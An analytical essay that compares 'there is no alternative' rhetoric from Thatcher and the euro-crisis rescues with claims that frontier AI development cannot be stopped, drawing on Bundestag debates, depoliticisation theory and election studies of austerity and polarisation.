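# Claims that frontier AI cannot be stopped, compared with "there is no alternative" in the euro crisis

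## The slogan, the euro crisis and the question about AI

"There is no alternative", often shortened to TINA, is a slogan politicians use to defend a policy as the only one possible, or the only one a country could tolerate. Margaret Thatcher made it famous in Britain from 1980. Thirty years later, during the euro crisis, European leaders used it to defend loans to indebted governments and the spending cuts that came with them. Critics argue that this took economic policy out of democratic debate and drove voters to populist parties. Some of the people who build and govern artificial intelligence now make a similar claim, that nobody can stop it and perhaps that nobody can slow or steer it either. If the critics are right about Europe, AI may provoke a similar reaction. But it is far from certain that they are right, and a technology still being built differs from a currency in trouble.

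### Thatcher's phrase

Thatcher argued in her *Speech to Conservative Women's Conference* on 21 May 1980, a year after taking office, that Britain was paying itself more than it produced. She said public-sector wages were higher than the country could afford, and earnings would have to rise much more slowly if inflation was to fall. She conceded that this would not easily win popularity, but said, "I believe people accept there's no real alternative." Later in the speech she described the alternative as going on as before, with more spending and therefore more taxes, more borrowing, higher interest rates, more inflation and more unemployment.

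Five weeks later, at the *Press Conference for American correspondents in London* (1980), a reporter passed on the worries of a businessman who supported Thatcher but found the policy dogmatic and feared that sound firms would go bankrupt. Inflation was about 18%. Thatcher replied that nobody could squeeze it out without pain, and that printing more money would lead to enormous unemployment and chaos. She called the squeeze "the lesser of two evils" and said the government had to go through with it "because there really is no alternative".

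Taken literally, those two remarks contradict each other, since a policy can be the lesser evil only if there is a worse alternative. Thatcher described another course, which she thought ruinous. Most people who use the slogan likewise mean that the alternatives are intolerable, not that they are impossible. The distinction matters because there is nothing to discuss if a policy is impossible, whereas calling it intolerable involves a forecast and a judgment about whose losses count most, and other people can dispute both.

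Norman St John-Stevas, a doubter in Thatcher's cabinet, nicknamed her "Tina", from the initials of "there is no alternative". In 2013 David Cameron used the phrase to defend his own spending cuts. *From 'one right way' to 'one ruinous way'?* (Séville, 2016) traces the rhetoric from Thatcher through the market-friendly centre-left of the 1990s to the euro rescue, and distinguishes several forms of it.

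### The euro crisis in outline

In 2010 sixteen countries shared the euro. They had one central bank, but each government borrowed on its own account, and none could print money or devalue its currency to ease its debts. The financial crash of 2008 left several with large deficits. Greece was the first to ask for help. On 22 April the European Union's statistical office again revised the Greek deficit upwards, investors demanded more interest than Greece could afford, and the government requested help the next day. Chancellor Angela Merkel gave this account to the German parliament on 5 May, in the Bundestag's *39. Sitzung* (2010).

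By then, the other euro governments had decided, on 2 May, to each lend to Greece and pool the loans, according to the text of the agreement published by Ireland's Law Reform Commission. The package came to €110 billion over three years, with €80 billion from the euro countries, including about €22.4 billion from Germany, and €30 billion from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in distress. Greece had to repay the money with interest. ForexLive's *Eurozone Set To Lend E80 Bln, IMF E30 Bln, Policymakers Say* reported that Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economic affairs, put the rate at around 5% and said that no lender would lose money.

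In exchange, Greece promised to cut public pay and pensions, raise taxes and loosen its labour laws. Such measures are called austerity, which means reducing a government's deficit through lower spending or higher taxes, often while the economy is weak. The European Commission (the EU's executive), the European Central Bank (ECB) and the IMF designed and supervised the programme, and their officials checked Greece's progress every quarter. Journalists called the three institutions the Troika. The critics rely heavily on the fact that voters don't directly elect any of them.

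The Irish Statute Book's *Euro Area Loan Facility Act 2010* (2010) reproduces the Greek loan agreement, which fourteen governments and KfW, a German state bank, signed as lenders. Germany, France and Italy put up the largest shares of the first €14.5 billion, according to domain-b's *Greece gets first tranche of €14.5 billion loans from EU* (2010). Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Cyprus also signed as lenders, but within about three years all four needed rescue loans of their own.

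On the night of 9 to 10 May 2010, with markets close to panic, European governments agreed on a safety net of up to €750 billion for euro countries that lost access to credit. It consisted of €60 billion from the EU itself, guarantees of up to €440 billion from the euro states and up to €250 billion from the IMF (Merkel 2010, *Regierungserklärung von Bundeskanzlerin Dr. Angela Merkel*). The euro countries' rescue funds eventually paid out €17.7 billion to Ireland, €26 billion to Portugal, €6.3 billion to Cyprus and €41.3 billion to Spain, according to *Financial assistance* by the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the permanent rescue fund. Spain used the money to repair its banks.

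Greece needed far more. By July 2015 it had drawn €52.9 billion in the first pooled loans, €130.9 billion from the temporary fund that preceded the ESM, and €34.8 billion from the IMF, according to the *FAQ document on Greece* (2015). A third programme followed, and the October 2017 payment brought the total to €273.9 billion, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Completed support programmes*.

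So politicians had to defend the rescue both to Germans, who asked why they should lend, and to Greeks, who asked why they should accept the cuts. Leaders told both that there was no alternative.

### Two claims of necessity

In a speech to the Bundestag on 5 May 2010, Merkel said that aid for Greece was "alternativlos", without alternative, if the euro area was to remain financially stable. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the forces behind progress in the underlying technology are too strong to stop, though people can still steer how it happens.

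TINA and inevitability claims are both necessity claims, the first about economics and the second about technology. An inevitability claim is a statement that the development of frontier AI will go on whatever anyone decides, or that nobody can slow or steer it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building stronger ones. Some inevitability claims rest on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Others rest only on the belief that if one company or country stops, a rival will carry on.

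Merkel was telling parliament that the government had to take a particular action, whereas someone who calls AI unstoppable is usually telling governments that they cannot stop it.

### The argument in four links

Germans were making a short version of the critics' argument within months of the Greek rescue. On 18 January 2011 the jury of Unwort des Jahres, an award for the year's most objectionable word, gave the title for 2010 to "alternativlos". The jurors, most of them linguists, objected that people who use the word imply, wrongly, that a decision never had alternatives and so needs no discussion. Such claims had come too often that year, they wrote, and threatened to deepen the public's disaffection with politics. They offered no data. Disaffected citizens may also simply stay at home on election day, so the warning fell some way short of a theory of populism. The full argument has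 four links:

1. Leaders claim that only one policy is possible or tolerable.
2. Debate narrows, because rival policies no longer get a serious hearing.
3. Governments and other institutions protect the policy from voters.
4. Voters who see no choice among the usual governing parties turn to populists.

Any of these can be false while the others are true, and each needs evidence of its own.

The easiest thing to establish is that leaders make the claim, but a few famous quotations are not enough to show it. We also need to know who spoke, to whom and how often, and what other reasons they gave. Merkel, for example, did more than say there was no alternative; she gave reasons that opponents could dispute. She argued that a Greek default could set off a chain reaction among banks and other euro members, and that a new financial crisis would cost Germans jobs.

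The narrowing of debate is harder to show. Political scientists use the term depoliticisation for moving a decision out of open political dispute, either by argument or by handing it to bodies that voters do not control. The signs would be opposition parties that stop proposing alternatives, news coverage that drops rival options, or parliaments that approve large measures in a hurry. The Greek loans provide evidence both for and against such narrowing. The Bundestag gave the bill its first reading on a Wednesday and had passed it with a large majority by that Friday. But a claim of necessity can also provoke the dispute that the speaker hoped to avoid. Social Democrats, Greens and members of the Left heckled Merkel throughout her speech, and the loudest complaint was that she had dithered for weeks.

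Shielding, or protecting a policy from voters, leaves clearer traces. It covers any step that keeps elections, referendums or parliaments from reversing the policy, such as a treaty, a constitutional debt limit, a loan contract that binds the next government, or a referendum that leaders call off. For AI, the evidence would be laws that forbid legislatures or regulators to act. The real test is whether a government elected on a promise to change course manages to do so. Shielding can constrain some parliaments more than others. Merkel assured the Bundestag on 19 May that it would keep its authority over the budget and that the euro states would have to approve each loan from their part of the safety net unanimously. A borrower's parliament, by contrast, could refuse the conditions only by giving up the money.

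The critics' case is weakest on how voters reacted. Populism is politics that sets a wronged people against a self-serving elite, and it can be left-wing or right-wing. Its rise matters here because it displaces the mainstream parties, the centre-left and centre-right parties that regularly govern. Election results can show that populists gained after a necessity claim, but not that the claim caused the gain, since people also lost jobs and savings in the crisis and voters punish governments for that anyway. Better evidence would compare people who lost about as much but differed in how much choice they believed their government had. It would also separate populism from other kinds of backlash, such as protesting, telling pollsters they dislike a policy or electing the other mainstream party. Similarly, public unease about AI does not prove that any party will gain from it.

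### Whether the claim is true, and what it does

People who argue about TINA often confuse whether the necessity claim is true with what happens when leaders make it.

People disputed from the start whether there was an alternative to the Greek loans. A Bundestag committee report records the view that there was none, and adds that the experts at a hearing on 5 May had shared this assessment. But *Keinen Euro nach Athen tragen*, a study by the German think tank cep from when a Greek default was still only a possibility, had already argued that if Greece could not pay, IMF support was preferable to a bailout by the euro states. Governments could also have made the banks that had lent to Greece take losses at once. In her speech of 19 May, Merkel said she saw "keine vernünftige Alternative" (no reasonable alternative) to the wider safety net, but she also described proposals from the negotiations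 that Germany had refused because they would have made all members liable for each one's debts. The qualifier "reasonable" was honest, because other plans existed and she judged them unlawful and economically unsound. Whether she was right is a question for economists and lawyers that an election cannot settle.

In Séville's account, TINA makes certain policies easier to carry out but also obstructs democratic procedure and deliberation. Neither effect depends on the claim being false. Even if the loans really were the only way to save the euro, citizens might have resented hearing that their opinion made no difference. Voters might also have shrugged off a false claim and judged the government on unemployment. Whether another policy was available is therefore a separate question from whether TINA fed populism or whether it was wise for ministers to defend the policy in those words.

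With AI the two questions are harder to separate, because believing the claim can help make it true. A company that expects its rivals to press on regardless has a reason to do the same, and a government that thinks regulation is futile will not try it. Something similar happened in the euro crisis, when investors who feared a default pushed up interest rates and brought the default closer. But Merkel and her colleagues had to decide within days on a loan of known size. No one has set a comparable deadline for AI. Companies and governments make decisions about it one at a time, over years, and their beliefs about each other can change in between.

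## How governments used necessity to close debate over the euro rescue

In January 2010 European leaders were still denying that anyone was preparing a rescue for Greece. Papadimitriou and Zartaloudis (2014), in *European Discourses on managing the Greek crisis*, quote Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the ECB, calling the Greek deficit "a problem that has to be solved at home". By May the same leaders were calling a rescue unavoidable. Politicians who reverse themselves owe people an explanation, and "there is no alternative" is a quick one. Saying so also changes the debate that follows, and the German parliament's records for May 2010 show how.

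### How the claim works

A government in a crisis usually has several options, each with its own drawbacks and losers. Someone who claims necessity reduces them to the government's policy and disaster, which makes the choice easy. The details of the policy also seem petty compared with disaster, even though people will have to live for years with the interest rate on a loan or the pace of the cuts. When Merkel asked the Bundestag on 19 May 2010 to back the €750 billion safety net, she invited members to set the technical details aside for a moment. Those details included a German guarantee of €123 billion, which could rise by a fifth. She said that far more was at stake than these figures or a currency.

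When a government presents its policy as the only alternative to disaster, anyone who opposes it seems either to want the disaster or to misunderstand the problem. Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who led the Social Democrats in parliament, complained of this in the same debate. Two weeks earlier, his party had demanded that the financial industry pay a substantial part of the costs, and the governing parties had called it naive and ignorant. Now Merkel was treating the demand as a matter of course. Members of the coalition applauded when he reminded them of the insult, according to the transcript (Deutscher Bundestag, 2010).

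Governments also shifted responsibility to others. Merkel blamed euro members that had lived beyond their means, and compared the financial markets to an accelerant on a fire. Leaders in the indebted countries blamed Brussels and Berlin for imposing austerity. Alonso (2014), in *'You can vote but you cannot choose'*, points out that creditor and debtor governments both said there was no alternative to austerity and disagreed only about whose fault that was. Neither side told its own voters much about the decisions they had taken together in the European Council, where heads of government meet. Mariano Rajoy, the Spanish prime minister, gave the debtors' version in February 2013: "I have not fulfilled my promises but I have fulfilled my duty."

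The euro area's heads of state and government also set a deadline on 7 May 2010, when they promised Greece its first payment before 19 May (Staats- und Regierungschefs des Euro-Währungsgebiets, 2010). Steinmeier said that on the morning of 7 May a member of the Free Democrats, Merkel's coalition partner, had assured the Bundestag that Germany would not pay a cent more than the €22.4 billion in the Greek bill. By the afternoon European governments were discussing a rescue some twenty times as large.

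The bill for the wider safety net had its first reading on 19 May, and the budget committee began questioning experts shortly after noon that day. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll 21. Sitzung* (2010) records the Social Democrat Carsten Schneider saying at that hearing that members had hardly had a chance to speak to experts. Norbert Barthle, from Merkel's own party, agreed that they had to pass things in great haste. The euro states had not yet finished the contract for the company that was to raise the money, though Merkel offered to hold back payments until members knew the contract's terms. The Bundestag passed the bill on 21 May. Most Social Democrats and Greens abstained, and the Left voted against.

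Steinmeier conceded that the crisis might have made such haste unavoidable, but he complained that Merkel had helped to create it by putting off a decision for weeks with a state election in North Rhine-Westphalia in mind. She had answered that charge on 5 May, arguing that early help without a Greek programme of cuts would have taught other indebted countries to expect easy money. The deadline did bind everyone in May, but they disagreed about whether it had been avoidable in March.

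### Right, possible and ruinous

Séville sorts claims that there is no alternative into three forms. Thatcher's was "one right way", in which the speaker believes a doctrine is correct and other policies are possible but mistaken. Under Tony Blair the claim became "one possible way". Globalisation had supposedly ruled out other policies, because money and jobs would leave any country that taxed or regulated too heavily, whichever party governed it. Blair told the Labour conference in 2005 that people who wanted to stop and debate globalisation might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer. The euro crisis brought "one ruinous way", in which the speaker need not praise the policy and warns only that any other course ends in ruin.

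Opponents have to answer each form differently. They can answer a doctrine with another doctrine, and they can refute a claim of impossibility with a single counterexample, such as a Nordic country with high taxes and a thriving export industry. A warning of ruin is much harder to answer, because the only conclusive test is to take the risk. In practice politicians mix the forms, so the labels describe what each period stressed. Thatcher, for example, was already warning of ruin in June 1980, when she predicted chaos if her government printed money.

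Séville also distinguishes between leaders who use the claim strategically and those who believe it. A strategic leader may know of other policies but deny that they exist to get an unpopular bill through parliament, while a sincere one may see no other policy. Both say the same thing, but the sincere leader might change course if someone produced a workable alternative, whereas the strategic leader already knows of one.

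Merkel is hard to place on this scale, partly because she had a legal reason for her choice of words. The EU treaty says that member states are not liable for one another's debts. Ulrich Häde, a law professor, told the budget committee that euro states could lawfully lend to one another only as a last resort, when the currency union itself was in danger. In the Bundestag transcript for 5 May, "alternativlos" appears as the last of four conditions for lawful aid to Greece. The German stabilisation act, in a translation by the Federal Ministry of Finance (2012), likewise permits emergency measures only if they are "indispensable to safeguard the stability of the euro area as a whole". If Merkel had called the loans merely the best of several policies, she would have given her opponents an argument to use in the Constitutional Court. "Alternativlos" was therefore partly a legal term, but in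 political debate it sounded like an order to stop talking.

Séville also argues that the constraints came from earlier choices. Governments had created a currency without a common budget, barred the central bank from lending to them directly, and let capital move freely across borders. Merkel gave an example on 5 May, when she recalled that many people had warned in 2000 against admitting Greece to the euro, and said that politicians must have settled the matter early on political grounds. She then declined to discuss that decision, saying the debate would look backwards and free nobody from the facts of 2010.

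Merkel was right that looking back would not help. A prime minister with a bond falling due cannot renegotiate the 1992 Maastricht treaty. But a government that never looks back will describe its predecessors' decisions as if nobody had made them, and it will be less careful about the constraints it creates for its successors. Two weeks later, Merkel did look back a little, saying that the Maastricht and Lisbon treaties had both failed to tie Europe's economies together and that the currency union could not last without such ties.

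### Merkel's argument, step by step

Put in order, the case she made on 19 May runs like this:

1. The euro as a whole is in danger.
2. If the euro fails, Europe fails, and nobody can foresee the consequences.
3. Only the safety net, on the conditions that Germany has negotiated, will avert the danger.
4. Therefore the Bundestag must approve it.

The evidence for the first premise was good, as the central bankers' testimony shows. The second premise is the one people remember: "If the euro fails, then Europe fails", in AP's translation. This was a bold political forecast, since eleven of the EU's 27 members did not use the euro in 2010 and the European project had managed without a common currency for four decades. Perhaps Merkel meant that a chaotic break-up would badly damage relations between governments for a generation, which is plausible. But she said that the political consequences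 were not even imaginable, which left no way to weigh them against the cost of preventing them.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Panic in the markets showed that governments had to act before Monday morning, but not that they had to adopt this particular plan. The safety net came with other measures Merkel wanted, including faster deficit cuts in every member state, harsher penalties for governments that overspent, and a "stability culture" for all of Europe whose rules would follow the strong members rather than the weak ones. She said that the rescue could work only once every country had sped up its cuts. That was an economic claim that many economists rejected, and a bad week in the bond market could not prove it. The need for an emergency loan made the terms of the loan, and then a programme for the next decade, seem urgent too.

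Merkel's speech omitted several options or mentioned them only to reject them, including immediate losses for Greece's private creditors. She did say that Europe needed a procedure for orderly state insolvency, which EUobserver's *Euro is facing 'existential crisis,' Merkel says* reported in its first sentence. Birgit Homburger of the Free Democrats wanted such a procedure so that creditors would share the costs. Both were speaking of a later reform. The euro governments agreed to cut the value of privately held Greek bonds in October 2011, seventeen months after the speech. By then, some of those creditors had sold their bonds or been repaid.

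Joint borrowing was another option. Merkel refused shared liability in the May negotiations, and when the opposition later called for common European bonds, she again said that sharing the risks was no solution, according to the Duitsland Instituut, a Dutch centre for German studies.

Merkel praised the independence of the ECB but did not mention that it had begun buying government bonds on 10 May, which Schneider thought was unsettling the markets more than anything else. Two years later, in July 2012, the bank's new president, Mario Draghi, promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro. Interest rates in southern Europe fell steeply, although the bank never had to spend anything under the bond-buying scheme that followed. Economists who think a central bank's guarantee was the missing alternative rely heavily on that episode. The episode does not show whether the ECB could lawfully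 have given such a guarantee in 2010, or whether it would have. Merkel did not discuss slower cuts or softer loan terms either. As for a Greek exit, she had called in March for a treaty change that would let the euro area expel persistent rule-breakers, but in May she asked only for a power to suspend their votes.

Germans went on arguing about the rescue. The opposition wanted a tax on financial transactions, and Merkel promised to press for one abroad. The German financial regulator had banned several kinds of speculative trade at midnight before her speech. Homburger claimed that a Bundestag resolution had helped to move European governments towards stricter rules for hedge funds. Secondary parts of the policy, such as financial regulation, thus remained open to dispute despite the claim of necessity, and parliament won something there, but the loans and the austerity attached to them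 were much harder to challenge.

### What the defenders knew in May 2010

Axel Weber, president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, gave the committee an account of that week. On Wednesday 5 May he still hoped that the Greek loans would contain the trouble. On Thursday the Dow Jones index in New York fell by 1,000 points, for reasons nobody fully understood, and the euro dropped sharply. By Friday afternoon trading in French government bonds had thinned out in New York, and only German bonds still traded freely. Finance ministers and central bankers from the G7 countries conferred by telephone. Weber said everyone saw the danger of letting the Asian markets open on Monday without a decision.

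Weber (2010) warned in his written statement of serious contagion to other members of the currency union and beyond it. In a paper the same month, the Bundesbank (2010) described tensions that threatened to become an "unstoppable avalanche". Even Steinmeier, who had spent most of his speech attacking Merkel, said that the decisions of that weekend were right and necessary.

Defenders also answered those who preferred default. Greece's 2009 deficit was 15.9% of national income by the final count, and interest made up only about a third of it. If Greece had stopped paying its creditors altogether, it would still have been spending far more than it raised, and nobody would have lent it the difference. Default without a loan would therefore have meant immediate and harsher austerity. Leaving the euro would also have meant a new currency that lost value while most debts stayed in euros, and savers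 who expected the exit would have emptied the banks. Portuguese and Spanish savers might have done the same.

This is a strong case for a large loan in May 2010, but it doesn't quite show that there was no alternative, and Weber did not say there was none. He admitted that nobody could prove the danger in concrete terms, and he called the decisions "vertretbar" (defensible), which implies that other decisions could also have been defensible. In 2013 the IMF reviewed its own part and found that the first Greek programme had given the euro area time to build defences, but that an earlier debt write-down would have been better for Greece. The delay had allowed private creditors to exit, leaving public lenders with the debt.

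Urgency also became a weaker argument as the crisis went on. In May 2010, governments had one weekend to act before markets opened in Tokyo. Greece's last programme ended only in August 2018, and for most of the years in between, governments could consider other terms for Greece without such a deadline.

### How the policy outlasted the panic

Speeches were not binding, so any parliament might have dropped the policy once the panic had passed. Contracts, rules and appointments made that difficult. Political scientists had described such devices before the crisis. In *New Labour and the politics of depoliticisation* (2001), Peter Burnham described how Blair's ministers distanced themselves from decisions, keeping much of the influence while avoiding much of the blame. In *Depoliticisation* (2006), Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller distinguished three methods by which a government can do this.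 It can hand a decision to an independent body, tie itself to a rule, or persuade people that the matter is beyond any politician's control.

"There is no alternative" is a case of persuasion, and governments used it alongside the other two tactics in the euro crisis. Flinders and Buller argue that the politics does not disappear, because somebody still decides, in a place voters find harder to reach. By contrast, Colin Hay argues in *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) that politics exists only where people have a choice, so a minister who says an issue is down to fate removes it from politics entirely. Hay thinks politicians who talk this way have earned some of the contempt voters feel for them.

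Peter Mair argued in *Ruling the Void* (2013) and earlier papers that elected politicians would go along with it because governing parties face two demands. They should be responsive, doing what their voters want, and responsible, honouring treaties, debts and the commitments of earlier governments. Mair thought that the two had become harder to reconcile over decades as commitments piled up, and that parties in office increasingly chose responsibility.

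Alonso applies this to the euro crisis and finds that the burden fell very unevenly. Governments in the creditor countries could be responsive, giving their voters the strict terms they wanted, because governments in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain had to be responsible. On Alonso's account, politicians in strong countries defeated politicians in weak ones, contrary to the common claim that technocrats defeated politicians.

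On 7 May 2010 Barthle told the Bundestag that the loan conditions were part of the German law on aid to Greece (Deutscher Bundestag, 2010). A Greek minister who wanted to change a pension cut therefore had to persuade lenders who answered to other parliaments. The lenders went further in Portugal, where they negotiated a programme with a caretaker government in May 2011, a month before an election. The main opposition parties endorsed it before the vote, so although voters replaced the government, every party likely to lead the next one had already accepted the programme.

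On 31 October 2011, after months of strikes, the Greek prime minister, George Papandreou, announced a referendum on a second rescue. Markets plunged. Merkel and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, began to speak openly of a Greek exit from the euro, which Papadimitriou and Zartaloudis read as an attempt to make Papandreou withdraw the plan. He dropped it on 3 November and soon resigned. On 11 November Lucas Papademos, a former vice-president of the ECB, succeeded him at the head of a coalition. In Italy, Silvio Berlusconi resigned on 12 November, having lost his majority while interest rates on Italian debt climbed. Four days later Mario Monti, an economist and former European commissioner, became prime minister with no party politicians in his cabinet.

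The Greek and Italian parliaments both gave the new governments large votes of confidence, and both constitutions allow a prime minister who has never stood for election, so it goes too far to call those two weeks a coup by bankers, as critics often do. Papandreou's referendum would also have left Greece waiting for weeks without knowing whether its next loan would arrive. But within those two weeks, the Greek government had abandoned the referendum under threat, and Greece and Italy both had new prime ministers whom voters had not chosen for the job.

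Governments then wrote austerity into law. Spain amended its constitution in September 2011, without a referendum, to limit deficits and give debt payments priority. Twenty-five EU states signed the Fiscal Compact on 2 March 2012, and the treaty came into force on 1 January 2013. In most cases it limits a government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for the ups and downs of the economy) to 0.5% of national income. *The "eternal character" of austerity measures in European crisis policies* (Pühringer, 2017) takes its title from Merkel's description of the rules. The treaty calls for national laws of "binding force and permanent character, preferably constitutional", and has no procedure for leaving. Pühringer infers that its makers wanted the policy to survive a change of majority. In 2011 Merkel had spoken of shaping parliament's role so that it "nonetheless conforms to the markets".

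Pühringer also studied press coverage of the treaty, using about 800 articles from three Austrian newspapers between December 2011 and July 2012. Arguments for austerity dominated, and they were often moral, treating a government that spent its way out of a slump as irresponsible. This is some evidence that debate narrowed, but a study of one country's quality papers, with no earlier period for comparison, cannot show that claims of necessity narrowed it. Coverage peaked in May 2012, mainly because François Hollande was running for president of France on a promise to renegotiate the treaty. The election reopened the debate, but after winning, Hollande obtained only a separate agreement on growth and had the French parliament ratify the treaty unchanged that autumn.

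But "eternal" was an exaggeration. Austria adopted the treaty by a simple majority. In 2016 the EU decided not to fine Spain and Portugal for breaking its deficit rules, and in 2020 it suspended the rules because of the pandemic. Germany loosened its own constitutional debt limit in March 2025 to pay for defence and infrastructure. The mainstream parties of a strong country can get such rules relaxed when they want to, but the rules are much more binding on an outsider who has just won an election in a weak country.

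### The Greek vote of July 2015

On 25 January 2015 Greeks elected Syriza, a left-wing party that had promised to end austerity and keep the euro. A few days later Jean-Claude Juncker, president of the European Commission, told the newspaper *Le Figaro* that there could be no democratic choice against the European treaties. Five months of negotiation produced no agreement. At the end of June the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, called a referendum on the lenders' latest terms. The ECB refused to raise the limit on emergency credit to Greek banks, and the government closed the banks and restricted withdrawals to €60 a day.

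On 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the terms. On 13 July, after an all-night summit, Tsipras accepted conditions at least as severe in exchange for a third rescue of up to €86 billion. Parliament passed the first of the required laws within three days. Dozens of Syriza MPs refused to support them, so Tsipras needed the votes of the parties he had defeated in January.

This episode fits the critics' account of shielding better than any other. The Greek government won office promising to change course, held a referendum, received a clear no and then did the opposite of what voters had chosen. Even so, it had an alternative. The German finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, had proposed that Greece leave the euro for a time, and some in Syriza were ready to do so. But Tsipras had assured voters that a no would not mean leaving, and polls found that most of them wanted to stay. He judged exit intolerable,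 as Merkel had judged a Greek default intolerable in 2010. The lenders also had voters, and the Bundestag voted on 17 July before negotiations on the new loan could begin. In September Greeks re-elected Tsipras, who was by then promising to carry out the programme.

Portugal fared differently. Its rescue had ended in 2014, and in November 2015 a Socialist government took office with the support of parties further to the left. During 2016 it reversed the cuts in public-sector pay and still reduced the deficit. Much of what shielded austerity from debate seems to have been the need for the next loan instalment. Portugal's government no longer needed one, and it had more freedom to change policy than the talk of necessity had suggested.

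### A party called Alternative

A German jury named "alternativlos" the most objectionable word of 2010, and commentators went on using it to mock Merkel's style of government. On 6 February 2013 a group of conservatives and economists who opposed the rescues, among them Bernd Lucke, a professor in Hamburg, founded a party in Oberursel, near Frankfurt. They called it Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) in reply to the chancellor. Its first programme called for an orderly dissolution of the euro area and for private creditors to bear the cost of bad loans, two options the government had excluded in May 2010.

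Séville, in *Pitfalls of Discursive Depoliticisation in the Age of Populism*, presents the party as a consequence of how Merkel's government managed the crisis. She argues that the government explained the Greek rescue poorly and that its technocratic manner provoked demands for open debate and for putting German interests first. The party's name is good evidence of what annoyed its founders, but no evidence of why millions of people later voted for it. Lucke and his colleagues also objected to the loans themselves, so they might well have started a party even if Merkel had defended the same policy more humbly.

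Séville adds that the young AfD struggled to offer an alternative to a policy that the government had long presented as rational and self-evident. The party gradually shifted from the currency to fighting cosmopolitan and emancipatory values. She argues that later German governments tried to avoid saying that there was no alternative, because the phrase had become a scandal and a populist party was ready to exploit it. Politicians and journalists began to argue about how politicians argue, and depoliticisation itself became a political issue.

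## Whether austerity without an alternative moved voters to populist parties

If the critics are right, parties outside the mainstream should gain more after large cuts than after small ones, and most of all when the centre-left and centre-right both support the cuts. *Does Austerity Cause Polarization?* (Hübscher, Sattler and Wagner, 2023) tested the first prediction against 166 elections and the second in survey experiments with 8,800 people, and found support for both. But its category of non-mainstream parties includes Greens, regionalists and independents as well as populists, so the results are stronger evidence that voters left the usual governing parties than that they moved to populist ones.

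Their argument starts with a voter who dislikes, say, a pension cut. If a social democratic government made the cut, the voter has little reason to switch to the conservatives, who probably wanted a deeper one. If a conservative government made it, the social democrats may promise to be kinder, but they also cut spending when they were last in office, and voters judge parties more by that record than by their manifestos. The voter can then turn to a smaller party or stay at home. Radical-left parties usually oppose cuts outright. Radical-right parties have often defended pensions and benefits too, and they can link anger about cuts to complaints about Brussels or immigration.

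### Votes after large cuts

Hübscher and colleagues studied national elections in sixteen rich democracies between 1980 and 2016. Deficits shrink in a boom whatever governments do, so they measured austerity by deliberate spending cuts and tax rises instead. They used a database that economists had compiled from budget documents and the reports of international organisations, which also records how much each government expected these measures to reduce its deficit. Governments adopted at least one austerity package in 91 of the 166 parliamentary terms, and the median package was worth 1.9% of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's annual output.

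They then compared the size of the cuts in each term with the change in vote shares between the elections before and after it. Each 1% of GDP in cuts and tax rises went with a gain of about 0.7 percentage points for non-mainstream parties. This implies a gain of about 1.3 points for a median package and about 2.9 for a large one, of 4.1% of GDP. Abstention rose by 0.6 points with a median package and 1.2 with a large one. At the top of their estimates, sizeable cuts raised the non-mainstream vote by 3.5 points and abstention by 1.8.

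These are averages over very noisy data. In the simplest model that Hübscher and colleagues report, austerity accounts for only about 4% of the variation in non-mainstream gains. The estimate for votes hardly changes when they control for growth, unemployment, migration, the electoral system and lasting differences between countries, so it probably reflects more than a bad economy. The estimate for abstention is less certain and is not statistically significant in the strictest version of the model. Economic indicators also can't capture everything that happens in a crisis like Ireland's, where the banks collapsed and house prices halved.

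The five largest packages after 2008 give an idea of the variety. The changes in the last three columns are in percentage points.

| Country and term | Cuts and tax rises (% of GDP) | Governing parties' vote | Non-mainstream vote | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal 2011–15 | 11.9 | −11.7 | +8.2 | +2.2 |
| Ireland 2011–16 | 10.1 | −23.5 | +13.5 | +4.4 |
| Ireland 2007–11 | 8.4 | −29.6 | +8.7 | −2.9 |
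| Spain 2011–15 | 7.8 | −13.2 | +14.5 | −4.3 |
| Belgium 2010–14 | 5.7 | −1.5 | −5.2 | −0.2 |

Governing parties lost votes every time. Non-mainstream parties gained everywhere except in Belgium, where they had also lost support after large cuts in the early 1980s. More people voted than before in Ireland in 2011 and Spain in 2015, so disaffection there did not lead people to stay home.

Spain fits the critics' account best. The Socialists began the cuts in 2010, the conservative People's Party continued them, and the two parties together passed the constitutional limit on deficits. Both lost votes in 2015. But based on the average effect, cuts of 7.8% of GDP should have raised the vote share of non-mainstream parties by a little over five percentage points, and it rose by nearly three times that. Corruption scandals and unemployment above 20% probably explain much of the rest. In the vote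 shares that Hübscher and colleagues list, the largest newcomer was Ciudadanos, a market-friendly centrist party, with 13.9%. Podemos, the left-wing populist party that grew out of the protests against austerity, won 12.7%.

Greece is not among the sixteen countries because the database does not cover it. No other country in the euro crisis had such deep cuts or such an upheaval among its parties. Pasok, the centre-left party that signed the first loan agreement, fell from 44% of the vote in 2009 to 13% in May 2012. At that election Syriza rose from under 5% to 17%, and Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party, entered parliament with 7%. Syriza then won the January 2015 election with 36%. Including Greece would probably have raised the estimated average effect, though the increase would have come from one extreme case.

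### Measuring polarisation

When large central parties lose votes to smaller ones further out, the party system becomes more polarised. Russell Dalton proposed a widely used index of this in *The quantity and the quality of party systems* (2008). It places each party on a left-right scale from 0 to 10 and measures how far the parties lie from the average position, giving large parties more weight than small ones. Hübscher and colleagues use this form:

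P = √( Σ vᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² )

Here pᵢ is the position of party i, vᵢ is its share of the vote and p̄ is the average position, again with more weight for larger parties. Dalton doubles the result so that it runs from 0, when every party has the same position, to 10, when half the votes go to each end of the scale.

In a hypothetical country, four parties at 2, 4, 6 and 9 on the scale win 10, 40, 40 and 10% of the vote. Their average position, weighted by vote share, is 5.1. The squared distances from it are 9.61, 1.21, 0.81 and 15.21. Multiplying each by the party's vote share and adding the results gives 3.29. The index is the square root of that, 1.81, or 3.6 on Dalton's scale. If each central party loses five percentage points to its neighbour on the fringe, the shares become 15, 35, 35 and 15%, and the index rises to 2.10, or 4.2 on Dalton's scale.

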